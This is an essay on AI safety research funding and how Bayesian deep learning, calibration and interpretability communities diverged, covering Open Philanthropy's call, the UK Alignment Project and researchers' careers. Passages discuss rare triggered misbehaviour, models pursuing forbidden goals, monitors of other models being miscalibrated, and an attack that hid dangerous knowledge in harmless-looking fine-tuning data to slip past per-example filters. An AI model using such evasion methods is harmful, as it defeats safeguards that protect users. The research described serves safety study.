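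Open Philanthropy was generous to interpretability but demanding. Only one of its seven research areas on transparency, the use of interpretability methods on practical tasks, was among the eight areas it marked as favourites. It noted that these methods had rarely beaten methods that treat the model as a black box, so its detailed guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), required applicants in this area to compare their methods with the strongest black-box methods available. For research on finding features, the funder wanted proposals that addressed the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders, and it discouraged small changes aimed at raising an established score.

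Distributional shift appears in several areas, usually as a condition under which a method must still work. For example, Open Philanthropy wanted probes that still detect bad behaviour when the data change, as well as theories of when networks generalise badly.

Estimating rare misbehaviour, another favourite area, combines probability and interpretability. A model may behave terribly only in situations that testers are very unlikely to produce but that will occur in use. Suppose a certain phrase occurs in one prompt in a million, and the model misbehaves on 30% of the prompts that contain it and on no others. The overall rate is 3 in 10 million, so a tester who tries 100,000 random prompts has a 97% chance of seeing no misbehaviour.

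Importance sampling can help. The tester draws prompts from a different distribution $q$, in which the misbehaviour is common, and corrects for this with importance weights like those that Amodei and colleagues discussed in 2016:

$$P_p(\text{bad}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{bad output on } x]\right],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of prompts in use. Suppose the tester tries 1,000 prompts and puts the phrase in half of them. The model misbehaves on 150 of those, and each gets a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5 = 2 \times 10^{-6}$. The estimate is $150 \times 2 \times 10^{-6}/1000 = 3 \times 10^{-7}$, which is correct.

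A tester using importance sampling can choose the sampling distribution $q$ and collect as many relevant examples as needed, whereas a developer can only reweight an existing training set. But the tester must first find the phrase that triggers the bad output. Activation extrapolation is meant to avoid that search by modelling how the network's internal activations vary and estimating how often they would reach values that produce the bad output. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton found that importance sampling did better in their tests. Open Philanthropy still preferred to fund improvements to activation extrapolation, because it might work for behaviours too rare for anyone to find.

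This research concerns people's uncertainty about a model, whereas calibration research mostly concerns the model's uncertainty about its own answers. In its research area on inputs that make models misbehave, Open Philanthropy wanted cases where a model competently pursues a goal its developers tried to forbid. It excluded cases where the model merely hallucinates or misunderstands, because it expected such failures "to resolve over time" as developers made models more capable.

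That is a reasonable way to divide one area, but it would be a weak reason to neglect calibration. More capable models make fewer mistakes, but they don't necessarily become less confident in the ones they still make. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, found that further training made models more accurate but worse calibrated. Open Philanthropy didn't apply its reasoning to calibration in general. It also described its list as biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and expected to fund some work outside the list.

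### The UK Alignment Project

Bayesian methods were more prominent in Britain. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks, launched a fund for alignment research with over £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Canadian and Australian government bodies, and several charities as backers.

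The fund's research priorities include interpretability and probabilistic methods. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* states that AISI deliberately chose areas it thought the safety community underrated. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* invites work on rare misbehaviour, on combining formal logic with uncertainty, and on Bayesian methods for Bengio's Scientist AI.

The Bayesian part relies on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Ordinary training for reward teaches a model to give whichever answer scores highest. A GFlowNet learns to give each answer $h$ with a probability proportional to its reward:

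$$P(h) = \frac{R(h)}{\sum_{h'} R(h')}.$$

If two explanations of some data have rewards of 6 and 4, ordinary reward training favours always giving the first, whereas an ideal GFlowNet gives the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. When the reward is the prior probability of an explanation multiplied by the probability it gives the data, $R(h) = p(h)\,p(D \mid h)$, these proportions equal the Bayesian posterior probabilities.

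The approach moves Bayesian inference from a network's weights to explanations written in ordinary language, which people can read and question. It still faces two problems that researchers in Bayesian deep learning had struggled with for years. AISI lists the choice of prior as an open problem, and asks how to measure a GFlowNet's accuracy, since it is hard to draw samples from the ideal distribution to compare with the network's.

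Being listed as a priority is weaker evidence than receiving a grant, and the published totals do not show how much of the £27 million went to Bayesian work. AISI does not expect to run a similar programme in 2026, though it plans other academic grants.

### Careers that cross the divide

The careers of several people who shaped these fields do not divide neatly between them. Amodei and Olah both worked on the 2016 agenda and later moved to Anthropic. In 2022 they co-authored both the calibration study by Kadavath and colleagues and "Softmax Linear Units", an attempt to design a language model that is easier to interpret. Tom Conerly, the second author of the calibration study, later worked on Anthropic's first successful sparse autoencoders. These overlaps show that the two subjects could coexist in one laboratory, but they are only moderate evidence of a shared research programme, because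 company papers often have dozens of authors, some of whom may have had little to do with the ideas.

Steinhardt became an academic at Berkeley and continued to write broad agendas, including "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". By 2021 he was supervising a doctoral student, Meena Jagadeesan, who studied incentives and fairness. She was an Open Philanthropy AI fellow, in a class chosen from 397 applicants (*Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2021). Two others in the class, Collin Burns and Jesse Mu, were interested in using language to make models easier to interpret. Another, Tan Zhi-Xuan, was developing software for Bayesian inference about people's goals and values. That work was relevant to alignment but had little to do with uncertainty over a network's weights.

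Gal's career is the best counterexample. According to OATML, his Oxford group, he was a research director at the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, where he founded a team on safeguards, and he now advises AISI. His publications cover all three subjects of this history. In "Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features", he and his co-authors improve a low-compute method that treats only a network's final layer as uncertain. The usual version understates epistemic uncertainty because it ignores the earlier layers, and they prove that their correction never reduces the estimated variance.

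Gal and Sebastian Farquhar, both best known for work on uncertainty, also did interpretability research with Lisa Schut. They decoded the intermediate activations of language models answering in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and found that, for words that carry much of the meaning, the models first formed representations close to English and then translated them. Steering the models also worked better when the researchers computed the steering directions in English.

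Much of Gal's recent safety work belongs to neither field. He helped build AgentHarm, which tests whether AI agents will carry out malicious tasks, and helped study whether removing dangerous topics from training data makes a model harder to misuse. He and his colleagues also attacked services that let customers train a company's model further. Some defences look for individual training examples that seem harmful or unusual, so the team hid dangerous knowledge in small variations of harmless text, where no single example looked suspicious.

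### Uncertainty about the judges

In a 2024 position paper, Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argued that Bayesian deep learning is needed in the age of large-scale AI, citing language models that state wrong facts with high confidence. This example supports the need for better calibration more strongly than the need for Bayesian networks, because methods such as semantic entropy can detect some of these errors without a distribution over weights.

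Uncertainty estimates have a more distinctive use in tools that judge AI systems. Developers increasingly rely on one model to monitor another, and the monitor can also receive inputs unlike its training data. Suppose a monitor estimates a 1% chance of harm for each of 10,000 unfamiliar actions, but the true rate is 10%. The developer expects about 100 harmful actions and gets about 1,000. Improving the monitored model's calibration would not correct this error.

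Gal's group has started working on a version of this problem. In "Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models", Daniella Ye and colleagues estimate how uncertain a language model is when it checks each step of another model's mathematical reasoning. Their method measured the checker's uncertainty better than existing methods, and using the estimates made the checker more reliable. The study covers mathematics, where researchers can establish which steps are right. Calibrating a monitor for deception would be much harder, since nobody has a large set of real cases with known answers.

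### Whether this is ordinary specialisation

Fields usually divide as they grow, and this one grew a great deal. The British fund received more than twice as many applications as the Future of Life Institute did in 2015, and had several times as much money to award. No one can follow every part of a subject that large, so separate workshops and reading lists would probably have appeared even if nobody had changed their mind about which problems matter.

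Neighbouring subjects can also cite each other rarely for reasons unrelated to safety. Saphra found that over three times as many ICML 2020 papers referred to CVPR, the computer vision conference, as to any of the main computational linguistics conferences. A low rate of citation between Bayesian deep learning and mechanistic interpretability would therefore prove little on its own. A fair test would check whether that rate fell after 2016 and compare it with the rates between other pairs of subfields of similar size.

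The word "safety" now covers several subjects. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites a taxonomy of ways that AI could become dangerous, a method for certifying learned controllers, and a study of semi-supervised learning when the classes in the data don't match. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier writers for connecting distributional shift with safety only by informal analogy, and they derive mathematical links instead. One link is between covariate shift and data pruning, which means choosing a small part of a dataset that trains a model almost as well as the whole. In both cases a model must learn from one distribution of inputs and work on another. Liu and colleagues count pruning as relevant to safety because it lets researchers with little computing power build and examine advanced models, though someone worried about deceptive agents would probably not think of it as the same field.

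Specialisation explains the grant calls less well. Open Philanthropy's list grew from four directions in 2021 to 21 areas in 2025, and interpretability went from one direction to most of a group of seven. Uncertainty still had no area of its own, although it should have gained one if growth were the whole explanation. The funder's remark about its evaluators suggests one reason, which is that a list based on what evaluators already know will tend to favour subjects well represented in their community.

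But Open Philanthropy also helped fund the NSF programme, where distributional shift was a common theme. It supported both kinds of work through programmes that attracted different people, which looks more like a division of labour than a rejection of uncertainty research. The division may still have kept researchers apart, since engineers with NSF grants had little reason to meet interpretability researchers funded by the 2025 call.

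Differences in subject cannot explain every split in this history either. Mechanistic interpretability researchers and computational linguists remained separate communities for years while studying the same models with similar methods.

Mechanistic interpretability also depends more on safety funders than Bayesian deep learning does. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many people in the alignment community question the value of mechanistic interpretability, and warn that some researchers and money could leave if that became the general view. They expect others to continue out of scientific curiosity. Bayesian deep learning has been less exposed to this risk because it relied mostly on other funders.
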